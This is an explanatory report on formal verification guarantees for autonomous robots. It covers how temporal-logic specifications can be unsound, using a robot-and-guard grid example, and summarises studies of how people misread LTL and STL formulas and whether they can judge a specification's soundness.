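# Human understanding of formal verification guarantees for autonomous systems

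## What a formal safety guarantee says and what it leaves out

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, or a model of it, meets a precise written description of how it should behave. Computer scientists developed the methods for hardware and software, and researchers now apply them to mobile robots, drones and self-driving cars. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers on such applications, published from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 130 used model checking, in which a program checks the states that a model of the robot can reach and reports any that break the description.

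Engineers value a proof because it covers every run of a system that the model permits, including runs nobody thought to try, whereas a test examines only one run. But the proof starts from a description of what the system should do. Somebody has to write that description, or approve one that a tool has produced, and somebody has to judge whether it matches what people want, because the proof does not settle that.

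### A robot and a guard

A small example shows the parts of such a guarantee. A robot stands on a grid of squares, and its goal is 12 squares to the right in the same row. At each time step, the robot can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay put. A guard stands one square above the halfway point of the row and never moves. He catches the robot if it enters his square or one that shares a side with it. The operators want the robot to reach the goal within 30 steps without being caught. The layout is only an illustration, but Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, used a game with much the same rules in one of the MIT Lincoln Laboratory experiments on whether people can judge a robot's specification.

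The *planner* is the part of the robot's software that chooses a course of action, here a route and a timetable. The *controller* carries out that choice by turning instructions such as "next square to the right" into motor commands and correcting for wheel slip. A *trajectory* is a record of the system's state at each time step of one possible run. For this robot, it is a list of 31 squares, one for each step from 0 to 30. With five choices at each of 30 steps, an open grid has 5^30 trajectories, about 9 × 10^20. A *specification* defines precisely which trajectories the robot may follow. *Intent* is what the people responsible want the robot to do and avoid, whether or not anyone has written it down.

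### Temporal logic, with and without a clock

About half of the papers that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed state the properties they want to prove in a temporal logic, a logic for claims about what happens over time. The best-known is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* using a robot that patrols a building. An LTL formula is built from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", using "not", "and", and the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("next") and U ("until"). Operators can be combined, so G F kitchen means that the robot keeps returning to the kitchen forever, and F G kitchen means that from some moment on it stays there.

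LTL deals with order and has no clock. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which works on measured quantities and attaches an explicit time window to each operator. Its smallest unit compares a quantity with a threshold, for example "distance to guard ≥ 2". If φ and ψ stand for any STL formulas, then at time t:

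- G[a,b] φ holds if φ holds at every moment from t+a to t+b.
- F[a,b] φ holds if φ holds at one or more moments from t+a to t+b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ holds if ψ holds at some moment from t+a to t+b, and φ holds at every moment from t until then.

The operators F ("eventually") and G ("always") can both be defined from "until". F φ means "true until φ", and G φ means "not eventually not φ". Each operator's time window is measured from the step at which that operator is evaluated, so the window of a nested operator moves with the step being checked. Evaluated at step 0, G[0,20] F[0,5] (signal received) requires, for every step from 0 to 20, a signal at that step or within the next five, so the formula can depend on steps up to 25.

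STL's extra expressiveness makes verification harder. Tumova and colleagues note that verification problems are generally decidable for LTL, meaning that an algorithm can always settle them, but generally undecidable for STL. The robot and guard example avoids this difficulty because movement on the grid is in whole steps and the clock stops at 30.

The robot's owners want it to keep clear of the guard and reach the goal. Computer scientists call the first requirement a *safety* property, which means that nothing bad happens, and the second a *liveness* property, which means that the required thing does happen. Neither is enough alone. A robot that never moves stays clear of the guard but never reaches the goal, and a robot that goes straight along the row reaches the goal in 12 steps but passes under the guard at step 6. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) call the combination a reach-avoid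 requirement in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*. In the notation above, it is F[0,T](target) ∧ G[0,T](safe), where ∧ means "and" and T is the time allowed.

The terms "safety" and "liveness" can be confusing in practice. Strictly, a liveness property with a deadline is a safety property, because once step 30 has passed without an arrival, nothing later can correct the failure. Industrial engineers also use "safety" more broadly. According to Sogokon and colleagues, a "safety specification" in industry may include stability, or the absence of oscillations that would damage a drill.

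### Sound and unsound specifications

Suppose that an engineer writes the owners' wish down like this, counting distance in moves:

Specification A: F[0,30](at goal) ∧ G[0,20](distance to guard ≥ 2)

In English, the robot must be at the goal at some step from 0 to 30, and at least two moves from the guard at every step from 0 to 20. This looks right, and the natural detour satisfies it. The robot moves down one row, passes the guard at a distance of two moves, climbs back up and reaches the goal at step 14.

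But A also permits a plan in which the robot stands still for 16 steps and then walks straight along the row. At step 20, when the second clause stops applying, the robot is three moves from the guard. At step 22 it is directly beneath him. It reaches the goal at step 28, so the plan satisfies both clauses of A. In the real world, the guard would have caught the robot at step 22.

Specification B closes the hole by extending the second window:

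Specification B: F[0,30](at goal) ∧ G[0,30](distance to guard ≥ 2)

| Planned trajectory | Reaches goal | Closest to guard | Satisfies A | Satisfies B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight along the row at once | step 12 | 1 move, step 6 | no | no | guard catches it |
| One row down and round | step 14 | 2 moves, step 7 | yes | yes | arrives safely |
| Wait 16 steps, then straight | step 28 | 1 move, step 22 | yes | no | guard catches it |

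A specification is *sound* if at least one trajectory can satisfy it and every trajectory that satisfies it meets the intent. The term for this in the Lincoln Laboratory experiments is "valid". Specification A is unsound and specification B is sound.

These two verdicts rest on different kinds of evidence. The detour in the table arrives safely and satisfies both A and B, so it cannot help anyone tell the unsound specification from the sound one, and ten more detours by other routes would not help either. A specification is sound only if every trajectory it permits meets the intent, and even a thousand safe examples leave the other trajectories unchecked. The waiting plan satisfies A but ends in capture, so it is a counterexample that proves A unsound. Hurley and colleagues describe producing a counterexample as effectively a proof by contradiction.

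The proof that B is sound depends on its windows. Any trajectory that satisfies B is at the goal at some step no later than 30, and is at least two moves from the guard at every step from 0 to 30. So the robot arrives on time without being caught. The detour shows that at least one such trajectory exists, which completes the proof.

B is a little stricter than it needs to be. A robot that reached the goal at step 14 and then returned to the guard would have done all that its owners wanted, but B forbids this. The exact intent is (distance to guard ≥ 2) U[0,30] (at goal), which means the robot must keep clear of the guard until it reaches the goal, and must reach it by step 30. A sound specification must rule out all bad behaviour, but it may also rule out some acceptable behaviour. A can also be fixed by shortening its first window to [0,20] and leaving the second unchanged. Each of A's clauses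 is reasonable by itself. The fault lies in the ten steps between the end of one window and the end of the other, and a reader who checks the clauses one at a time can easily miss it.

Specification C goes wrong in the opposite direction:

Specification C: F[0,5](at goal) ∧ G[0,30](distance to guard ≥ 2)

The goal is 12 moves away, so no plan reaches it in five. C permits no trajectory, so it is vacuously true that every trajectory it permits meets the intent. The definition of soundness needs its first clause, that some trajectory can satisfy the specification, to exclude such cases.

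A real planner could choose the waiting plan. Many planners minimise some quantity, so suppose this one minimises moves to save energy. The shortest route is the straight one, which takes 12 moves, and the safe detour takes 14. Under A, the robot may not pass under the guard before step 21, so the plan with the fewest moves that satisfies A is to wait and then walk past him. The planner would return this plan, which ends in capture, together with a correct proof that it satisfies A.

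Besides a yes or no, STL gives each run a numerical score called *robustness*, which measures how far the run is from breaking a formula. This score does not reveal the danger either. For "distance ≥ 2" the score at each step is the distance minus two, and for G it is the lowest score in the window. On A's second clause the detour scores 0, since its closest approach is exactly two moves. The waiting plan scores +1, since it never comes nearer than three through step 20. The waiting plan, which the guard interrupts, therefore satisfies the clause by a wider margin than the detour, which succeeds. Under B the waiting plan scores −1, so robustness is only as good a guide to danger as the formula being scored.

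### The form of the guarantee

A formal guarantee has the standard form "under W, every trajectory of M satisfies S," where M is a model of the system, W is the set of assumptions about the world in which it operates, and S is the specification.

Suppose a wheel may slip at any step of the detour plan, in which case the robot stays where it is and tries the same move again. Over 30 steps there are 2^30 patterns of slips, about a billion, which is too many for any test programme to run. A model checker instead starts from the first square at step 0 and computes the set of squares the robot could be on at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. The route has 15 squares and there are 31 time points, counting step 0, so a table of 465 entries covers every pattern. Oded Maler's *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* describes this kind of calculation as a breadth-first simulation that handles whole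 sets of states at once.

None of the 15 squares is within one space of the guard, so the second clause of B holds however often the wheels slip, provided that the guard stays where he is and the robot's position reading is right. The first clause also requires the robot to make 14 good moves in 30 steps, so at most 16 can fail. The full guarantee is that if the guard does not move, the map and position readings are right, and at most 16 steps slip, then every trajectory satisfies B. On a greasy floor the robot could slip more than 16 times and arrive late, but the theorem would remain true because that case lies outside W.

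Software engineers worked out long ago what it takes to get from a theorem of this shape to the result that a customer cares about. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate three things. The requirement R is the state of affairs that the customer wants in the world. The environment properties are facts that hold whatever the machine does; they write E for these, and W serves the same purpose above. The specification S describes how the machine behaves at the points where it touches the world. The condition that ties them together is

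W, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S taken together, with no further knowledge of the world.

Jackson and Zave give the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying and that everybody who has paid can enter. The software cannot observe people entering. It can only detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock the barrier. To connect the requirement to the software, they use facts about the mechanism. A visitor must push before entering, a locked barrier does not move, and hydraulic damping keeps pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. From these facts they derive the rule that the software must lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds when the paid entries have run out. If the damping wore out, the software would still follow this rule, but a second visitor could slip in behind the first without paying.

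In the guard example, a proof that a planner obeys A establishes S, but W and A together do not entail R, because A's second clause ends at step 20 and under W the guard is still at his post after that. If the guard went off duty at step 20, A would be a sound specification, and the engineer who wrote it may have believed that he did. To judge a specification, the reader has to know both the formula and the world for which the engineer wrote it.

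Specification C contradicts W, so together they entail any statement, including R, even though no robot can be built to satisfy C. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, guards against this by requiring the specification, assumptions and known facts to be consistent with one another before anyone draws a conclusion from them.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* means showing that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. *Validation* means judging whether the specification captures the intent. Hurley and colleagues take this distinction from the IEEE standard, under which validation determines whether a product "solves the right problems". They add that some fields define the terms differently and that people disagree about whether the two are separate activities.

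The line between verification and validation is slightly less clear than the definitions suggest. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides each activity in two. Verification includes checking that the program meets the specification and that the specification, given the stated facts about the world, satisfies the *stated* requirement. Validation checks whether anyone missed a requirement or a relevant fact.

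In the guard example, once somebody has written the exact intent as the "until" formula above, a program can compare A with it and return the waiting plan as a counterexample, without a human having to spot the problem. But then somebody has to validate the "until" formula, and validation ends only when a person checks what is written against what they want. The intent fits in one line in a toy game, but Hurley and colleagues say they used winning as a stand-in for wishes that are hard to express as a formula, such as "complete the task safely" and "watch out for nearby cyclists".

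### Where a true proof can mislead

A correct proof can still mislead the person who relies on it. The running code may differ from the verified design, the model may not match the real world, or the specification may not capture what was intended.

For software, the step from design to code is the smallest of these. Maler contrasts the tiny gap between a model of a controller and the program that implements it with the large gap between a model of an engine and an engine. Mistakes are still possible. The model checker's table for the robot numbers its 31 steps from 0, so if a programmer starts a loop at 1, the proof does not apply to the program. Engineers can narrow the gap by generating code from the verified model or by running the real controller against a simulated world. They can also attach a monitor that checks the running program against the formula, but a monitor examines only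 one run at a time, so it lacks the proof's coverage.

W can fail because models of physical things are only approximations. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. The braking logic may have assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway, which is false when the aircraft slides on a film of water. Another of his examples is a car with an automatic handbrake. The brake must release when the driver wants to start, and the designers treat a rising engine speed as the sign that she does. The reasoning from that assumption is valid, but on a hot day the air conditioning can raise the engine speed and release the brake when the driver doesn't want to start.

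The same fault can occur in a single term of a formula. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes how, in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator reported the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, and the operators took it for the position of the valve. "Distance to guard" in specification B carries a similar risk. The robot's software computes this distance from a map and a position estimate, so B protects the robot only so far as the result is close to the true distance.

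A specification can also differ from what people intended, as the robot's behaviour at step 22 shows. Maler regards a formula that traces the true boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour as a premise of all verification. He thinks that, apart from some hardware and software components, very few systems with physical parts have such a formula, and he calls the verification of physical systems "in some sense, almost an oxymoron". He also observes that aeroplanes fly nevertheless, which suggests that engineers can build working systems without complete specifications. The harm from this gap is hard to measure. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements and hardly any to coding errors. Her claim is an expert's summary of many accident reports, and it does not separate formally verified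 systems from the rest.

For real machines, the intent often begins as prose. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project by Webster and others to prove that the control system of an unmanned aircraft follows the Rules of the Air, the regulations that bind human pilots. The regulations run to some 15,000 words, and the project formalised three short passages. Under one of them, two aircraft approaching head-on with "danger of collision" must each turn right. The regulation does not specify how near and how fast the aircraft must be for there to be a danger, so somebody has to decide this before a model checker can be used. The checker can then establish that the aircraft always turns right under the chosen condition. A person who can read both the English and the formula has to judge whether that condition is the one the regulators meant.

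## How people read and misread temporal logic

People have to know what a formula means before they can judge whether it matches the intent. An engineer who reads G[0,20] as "at some point in the first 20 steps" will not find the fault in specification A, however well she knows the guard's habits. Researchers have studied the understanding of formulas by itself since the 1990s, first with the specification language Z and later with LTL.

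### Trained readers of Z

Z is a notation built on set theory and logic, which engineers use to describe a program's data and the operations that change it. It lacks temporal operators, but it shares "and", "not", "if ... then" and "for all" with the temporal logics, and people make well-known errors with those words in ordinary English. In *Reasoning about formal software specifications* (1996), Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot set out to test whether people make the same errors in Z. Their *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (1997) tested computing scientists trained in logic and Z on syllogisms, which are arguments built from statements about "all", "some" or "none".

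The errors did carry over. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, found that people's conclusions depended on a statement's subject matter, which doesn't affect whether an inference is valid, and on whether its terms were positive or negative. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), the first of the Lincoln Laboratory experiments, reviews this work and singles out matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because its wording matches the rule. To find violations of the rule "if the guard is near, the robot is stopped", a reader has to check the moments when the robot is moving, which the rule never mentions. A reader with matching bias checks the moments when the robot is stopped, because that word is in the rule.

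The review also found that when a specification referred to familiar things, participants tended to reason from what they knew of those things instead of from the formula. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but did not help them interpret it correctly. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot point out in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* that such errors can stay hidden for a long time, because developers get little feedback on a specification until a project is nearly finished.

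Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer got better results in *Formal Specification Comprehension* (2014). They tested students in a course on specification and verification, mainly to find out whether common style guidelines make Z easier to understand. The students were right 89% of the time on the meaning of symbols, 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations, whose definitions leave some cases open. Siu and colleagues object that the best score is for recognising symbols, which is close to recall, and that everyone tested was still taking the course. The score on incomplete operations is the relevant one for specification A, which is faulty because it also leaves a case open.

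### The LTL surveys

The main work on LTL began with a talk. Two computer scientists at Brown University heard a roboticist introduce LTL to an audience that partly knew it already. The introduction contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. With two colleagues they then ran the study that Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) published as *Little Tricky Logic*. They split "understanding LTL" into three tasks:

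- English to LTL: write a formula for a sentence such as "The Red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first."
- LTL to English: say in plain words what a formula means.
- Trace matching: decide whether one given trace satisfies a formula. Each trace had four states followed by a fifth that repeats forever.

The study had four rounds. The first was in spring 2020, when 90 students in an applied logic course answered translation questions and wrote new ones for each other, which gave the team a list of 15 suspected misconceptions. The team turned the most productive questions into a survey about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. In 2021, 57 students from the next year's course took the survey, and then 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, 22 of them in formal methods. In the last round, in 2022, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they answered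 questions about a locomotive, so that the team could separate mistakes, which may be slips of attention, from misconceptions, which are wrong ideas about the logic.

This table gives the share of wrong answers in the three later rounds:

| Participants | Match one trace | LTL to English | English to LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 3% | 15% | 28% |
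| 11 students, 2022 | 14% | 24% | 47% |

The trace-matching figures count only the errors the team could assign to a misconception (64 of 513 answers, 4 of 116 and 14 of 99), so the true rates may be a little higher. The researchers' figures are based on few answers because each researcher got only nine questions, two of which asked for a formula.

The team created eleven labels to classify the errors. Two people independently labeled the same 28 formulas and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is complete agreement). Some apparent logic errors came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that blue is on now or later, or that it goes from off to on, and several students sensibly wrote a formula for the second reading. The team gave such answers a separate label, which accounts for 18 of the 154 labels on the formulas that students wrote in 2021.

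Another reason for caution is that all the students took the same course with the same instructor. They also read abstract formulas about lights without a verification tool, and might have caught some errors with a real system and a real tool. A tool would not catch every error, though, because an engineer who misunderstands the logic can build the same mistake into both the system and the formula, and the check then passes. Researchers at Lincoln Laboratory later reanalysed the survey answers for affirmation bias, the tendency to judge a specification sound whether or not it is.

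### Three misconceptions and the traces that expose them

The formulas below use → for "if ... then" and ¬ for "not". In the traces, "dark" means that neither red nor blue is on.

| Misconception | Formula | Trace | Verdict of someone who holds it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak until | red U blue | red forever | satisfied, because red stays on while there is no blue | violated, because blue never comes on |
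| Implicit "always" | red → F blue | dark, red, then dark forever | violated, because no blue follows the red | satisfied, because the formula is about the first state only, and red is off there |
| Implicit prefix | F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | red, dark, red, then dark forever | violated, because red comes on twice | satisfied, because red is off for good after its second appearance |

The first misconception is that "until" means the same in LTL as in English. In English, "Stay here until I call" leaves open whether the call will come, but an LTL "until" formula is true only if its second part eventually happens. Half the students in 2021 got this wrong, as did nine of the eleven in 2022 and two of the researchers.

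People sometimes read an LTL formula as if it began with G ("always") when it doesn't. A formula with no temporal operator constrains only the first state. Leaving out a needed G was the most common error when people wrote formulas, and it appeared in at least one answer to every question in every round.

The third formula is a common attempt at "red is on in exactly one state". People who write it seem to think that F refers to the first red state. It can refer to any red state, including the last of several, so the formula also needs to rule out earlier red states, as in (¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red). Twelve students made this error in 2021 and three in 2022, and four of the researchers' answers contained it. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

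These misconceptions affect a guarantee in different ways. Someone who writes red U blue with the weak reading in mind asks for more than she meant. The planner may then report that no plan exists, which alerts her to a problem. The other two errors leave a requirement out. Suppose the owners of a delivery robot want it to halt after every stop signal, and an engineer writes stop → F halt. If no signal arrives in the first state, the robot can ignore every later signal and still satisfy the formula, and a verifier will correctly prove that it does. In the 2021 student round, labels for a wrongly handled "always" and for other missing constraints made up 77 of the 154 labels on written formulas. So the most common writing errors tend to produce unsound specifications.

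### Runs that come to an end

Standard LTL describes runs that go on forever, but the guard game stops at step 30, and most robot missions end too. Many planning tools therefore use LTLf, a variant that interprets the same symbols over finite traces. In LTLf, X red ("red in the next state") is false at the end of a trace because there is no next state. LTLf adds a "weak next" operator, which is true at the last state.

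*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 3,000 answers collected over three years. Two groups were students taking an elective on LTLf planning at a UK university, and a third came from a research symposium on the same subject. The fourth was an embedded systems class at a US university, which answered an introductory questionnaire on ordinary LTL after reading the textbook and a harder one after a lecture. The table shows the share of wrong answers. Because the question sets differed between groups, the percentages are safer to compare along a row than down a column.

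| Participants | Match one trace | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| UK students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium researchers | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US students, before the lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| US students, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The researchers may have rushed the harder questions, since the team gave them 15 minutes during the symposium, though only ten of the 24 finished in that time. Eight more finished by the end of the event and six later that spring. The errors are not inevitable, since the UK students in 2023 answered 92% of the ordinary LTL questionnaire correctly after one lecture. But they had chosen an advanced course about this kind of logic. The embedded systems students, who are perhaps closer to the engineers who will meet a specification at work, got almost two thirds of their formulas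 wrong.

Some errors were specific to finite traces. One formula in the survey was G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), which requires that whenever red is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after. A finite trace satisfies this formula only if red never comes on, because each red state requires another red state two steps later and the trace eventually ends. A planner given the formula would therefore return a plan with no red in it. Seven people wrote instead that a trace needs at least three states to satisfy the formula.

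Beginners also had a misconception that the earlier surveys had missed. When students in the US class were asked to write that red cannot stay on for three states in a row, eleven of their answers used G(¬X X X red). The students who wrote them read X X X red as three red states in a row, but it refers only to the state three steps ahead.

### A tutor built from the misconceptions

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that the same group built using the catalogue. It sets multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option reflects a particular misconception. Suppose the learner needs a formula for the rule that whenever a locomotive's engine runs, its headlight is on at that moment or later. The right answer is G(engine → F headlight). The tutor creates wrong options by introducing mistakes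 that people are known to make, such as dropping the G to give engine → F headlight, or dropping the F to give G(engine → headlight). A random change, such as replacing → with "and", would give an option that hardly anybody would choose, and choosing it would reveal nothing about the learner.

After a wrong answer, the learner sees a trace on which the chosen formula and the right one have different truth values. After five or more wrong answers, the tutor shows a short text about the misconception it estimates to be most likely, giving more weight to recent mistakes. It also picks later questions that target that misconception.

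By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. A missing or assumed "always" accounted for 29% of the errors, and other missing constraints for 24%. The same two labels were the most common in the surveys of written formulas, which suggests that the pattern holds outside one classroom. This evidence is weakened by the tutor's design. Its wrong answer choices all come from the existing catalogue, so its data can show which known errors are common but cannot reveal new ones. The 2025 paper reports how people used the tutor but does not measure whether they improved.

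### Words, patterns and other notations

Between its first two rounds, the Brown course switched from the symbols G, F, X and U to Electrum, a language that uses the words "always", "eventually", "after" and "until". Students kept making the same kinds of error, and the new words introduced another. In English, "after" joins two clauses, but Electrum's "after" takes a single clause and means "in the next state". Some students wrote formulas of the form "red after not red", which Electrum accepted but gave a meaning they had not intended. The course renamed the operator "next_state", and the maintainers of the related language Alloy agreed to change their syntax so that such formulas produce an error.

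"Until" has a similar problem. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination." Most people would take this to mean that the motor then stops, but a robot that arrives with its motor still running can satisfy the formula motor U destination. Some survey participants made the same assumption when reading formulas. Slides for *Little Tricky Logic* show one who answered that nothing can satisfy (red U blue) ∧ G red, but a panel satisfies it if red stays on forever and blue comes on at some point.

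Specification patterns hide the temporal operators altogether. They are templates for common requirements, such as "whenever P happens, S follows", each with a prewritten formula. Czepa and Zdun (2020) compared patterns with LTL and with Event Processing Language, a query language for monitoring streams of events. Participants understood the patterns best and LTL worst. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of notation matters, but it concerns only requirements that fit a template.

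An English translation of a temporal logic formula can be as hard to read as the formula. The LTL tutor uses patterns to turn formulas into sentences, and when no pattern fits, it translates the formula piece by piece. For F(n → G z), it produces "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which Prasad and colleagues themselves call confusing and unnatural.

Siu and colleagues tested rewording on signal temporal logic. Each of their 62 participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English with one statement per line, and some as decision trees. The format had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants had to judge whether a specification would always win a game for the robot's team, so they could understand every line and still answer wrongly. The English version also kept the formula's structure and changed only its symbols, whereas a pattern replaces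 the whole nest of operators with one familiar idea. This may be why patterns helped and rewording did not.

### Why writing is harder than reading, and one trace easier than all

In every group of both LTL studies, people made the most errors when writing formulas and the fewest when matching a formula to a trace. Part of the gap between reading and writing comes from how the answers were marked. A person who translates red U green as "red is on until green is on" has copied the formula into English word by word, and the answer looks right whether or not she knows that green must eventually come on. Greenman and colleagues added the trace questions partly to catch this. Written formulas were marked more strictly. In the student rounds, a program checked whether each formula was equivalent to the right answer, and one missing G was enough to fail it.

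Someone reading a formula only has to decode a structure that is already there, while someone writing one has to notice requirements that the English sentence leaves unstated, such as the fact that "whenever" covers every state.

Matching a trace is easier still because there is a routine for it. Take G(red → F blue) and a trace that goes red, blue, red, dark, then dark forever, numbering the states from 0:

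1. F blue is true at states 0 and 1, since blue is on at state 1, and false from state 2 onwards.
2. red → F blue is therefore true at states 0 and 1, and false at state 2, where red is on and no blue follows.
3. G requires it to be true everywhere, so the trace violates the formula.

Checking whether one trace satisfies a formula takes at most 15 yes-or-no answers if the trace has five distinct states and the formula has three operators. Understanding the formula means knowing which traces satisfy it. With three lights, each state has eight possibilities, so there are 8^5 = 32,768 traces of the shape used in the surveys, and infinitely many if traces can be any length.

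A wrong formula can also agree with the right one on most traces. For "red is on in exactly one state", only the red light matters, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible patterns of red on and off. The correct formula accepts four of them. The faulty F(red ∧ X G ¬red) accepts those four and 11 others, so a reader who tries one pattern at random has about a one in three chance of finding the fault.

In a 2026 paper, ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues study when a finite set of example traces, each marked as satisfying or violating, can single out one LTL formula. No finite set can do so for F red ("red eventually comes on"). In any such set, red has come on by some step N in every satisfying trace. The formula "red comes on by step N" therefore classifies every trace in the set correctly, since red never comes on in the violating ones. But it differs from F red on a trace where red first appears at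 step N + 1.

People do well when software chooses the traces for them. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, recruited 50 online participants, most of whom knew no LTL. For each of three sentences, their program held several candidate formulas taken from answers in the earlier surveys. It showed participants traces on which the candidates disagreed and eliminated candidates based on which traces the participants accepted. Without ever seeing a formula, participants ended with the right one 56% of the time. In the two earlier studies, people trained in LTL had written a correct formula for the same sentences 43% and 44% of the time. The novices had an advantage, because the right formula was always among their candidates, while the trained people had to write one from scratch. Most of the gain also came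 from the "exactly one state" sentence, and the difference on the other two was not statistically significant.

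## Whether people can tell a sound specification from an unsound one

To validate a specification, an engineer has to read the formula correctly and then work out which plans it allows. For specification A, the second step includes checking whether any allowed plan ends in capture. Siu and colleagues tested this step by asking 62 people to judge short STL specifications for a robot playing capture the flag. On average, participants got fewer than half of them right.

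### A common claim that nobody had tested

The experiment was a response to the claim, often made by developers of programs that infer temporal logic formulas from examples of a system's behaviour, that the resulting formulas are "interpretable". According to Siu and colleagues, these developers seem to mean that the numbers in a formula stand for something definite, and sometimes also that the formula is fairly short. A neural network contains many numbers that don't stand for anything a person could name.

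One learned formula includes the clause G[470,491](z < 1.69). Anyone who knows the notation can see that z must stay below 1.69 from step 470 to step 491. Seeing what else a system that obeys the clause might do is much harder. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse the precise meaning of formal specifications with interpretability to humans.

To find out how much evidence supported the claim, the team searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly papers, for work from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret the specifications. Three of these cited social science research in support, but did not build its findings into their methods. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the specifications.

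The scoring scheme came from *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017), which applied it to a workshop's reading list. Of the 14 on-topic papers on the list that presented something to evaluate, four used data from experiments with people. The samples are small, but work on temporal logic seems to have used such data no more often than work in neighbouring fields, and perhaps less often.

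In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues later repeated the exercise on 18,254 papers about explainable AI and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher, because they read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user test" or "human evaluation", and counted all the others as untested. They point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. The temporal logic audit avoids this problem because the team scored every on-topic paper, but it covers only the papers that one query in one database returned. Some of its 25 papers may also have made a weaker claim than that a reader could validate a system from its formula.

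### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues recruited most of their participants from a pool of volunteers from the general public. They also emailed formal methods research groups other than their own to attract people with training. Each participant judged 30 cases picked at random from a set of 60.

A case consisted of a starting position on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home without being caught by a red player. Only some cases had red players, and these never moved. The participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, and could choose between three answers:

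- The specification is valid (sound).
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because it permits a plan with which blue loses.

Specifications B, C and A in the guard example would fall under these answers in that order.

Participants first learned the rules of the game and the STL notation and answered practice questions with feedback. The main test mixed formulas, indented English and decision trees (branching diagrams that lead from one condition to the next). The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. None was longer than a paragraph of text, and Siu told MIT News that any real system would need something much longer.

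Participants received $5 for finishing, 67 cents for each correct answer and $25 more for the highest score. They also rated their familiarity with formal methods from 1 to 5 and explained the rating. Some had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic, so the team lowered ratings that the explanations did not support. It never raised any. After these changes, 13 people had a rating of 4 or 5, and the team treated them as familiar with formal methods. The other 49 had lower ratings.

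The team expected people to do better if they had more education or knew formal methods, if the specification was simple, and if they saw it in a form other than a formula.

### An average score of 45%

Participants answered 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, so they learned something from the specifications. But half of the 60 cases were sound, so someone who answered "valid" every time would get 15 right on average, or 50%, and would have earned about a dollar more than the average participant.

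With 62 participants, the 95% confidence interval around the average runs from about 40% to just over 50%, so the group may have matched this mindless strategy but did not beat it. However, participants who saw that a specification was unsound but chose the wrong reason got no credit, although in practice the specification would go back to its author for either reason. People therefore noticed that something was wrong more often than the 45% average suggests.

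The scores varied too widely for luck alone to explain, so some people were better at the task than others. If everyone had been equally able, the standard deviation over 30 questions would have been about 9 points, less than half of what the team observed.

Familiarity with formal methods accounted for a little of this. It significantly predicted correct answers in the team's regression, which weighed several factors together. Its rank correlation with participants' scores was 0.28, which explains about 8% of the variation in rank. The result for education is less certain. Education was significant in the regression, but its simple correlation with score was not, and the team's categories combined degrees in very different subjects.

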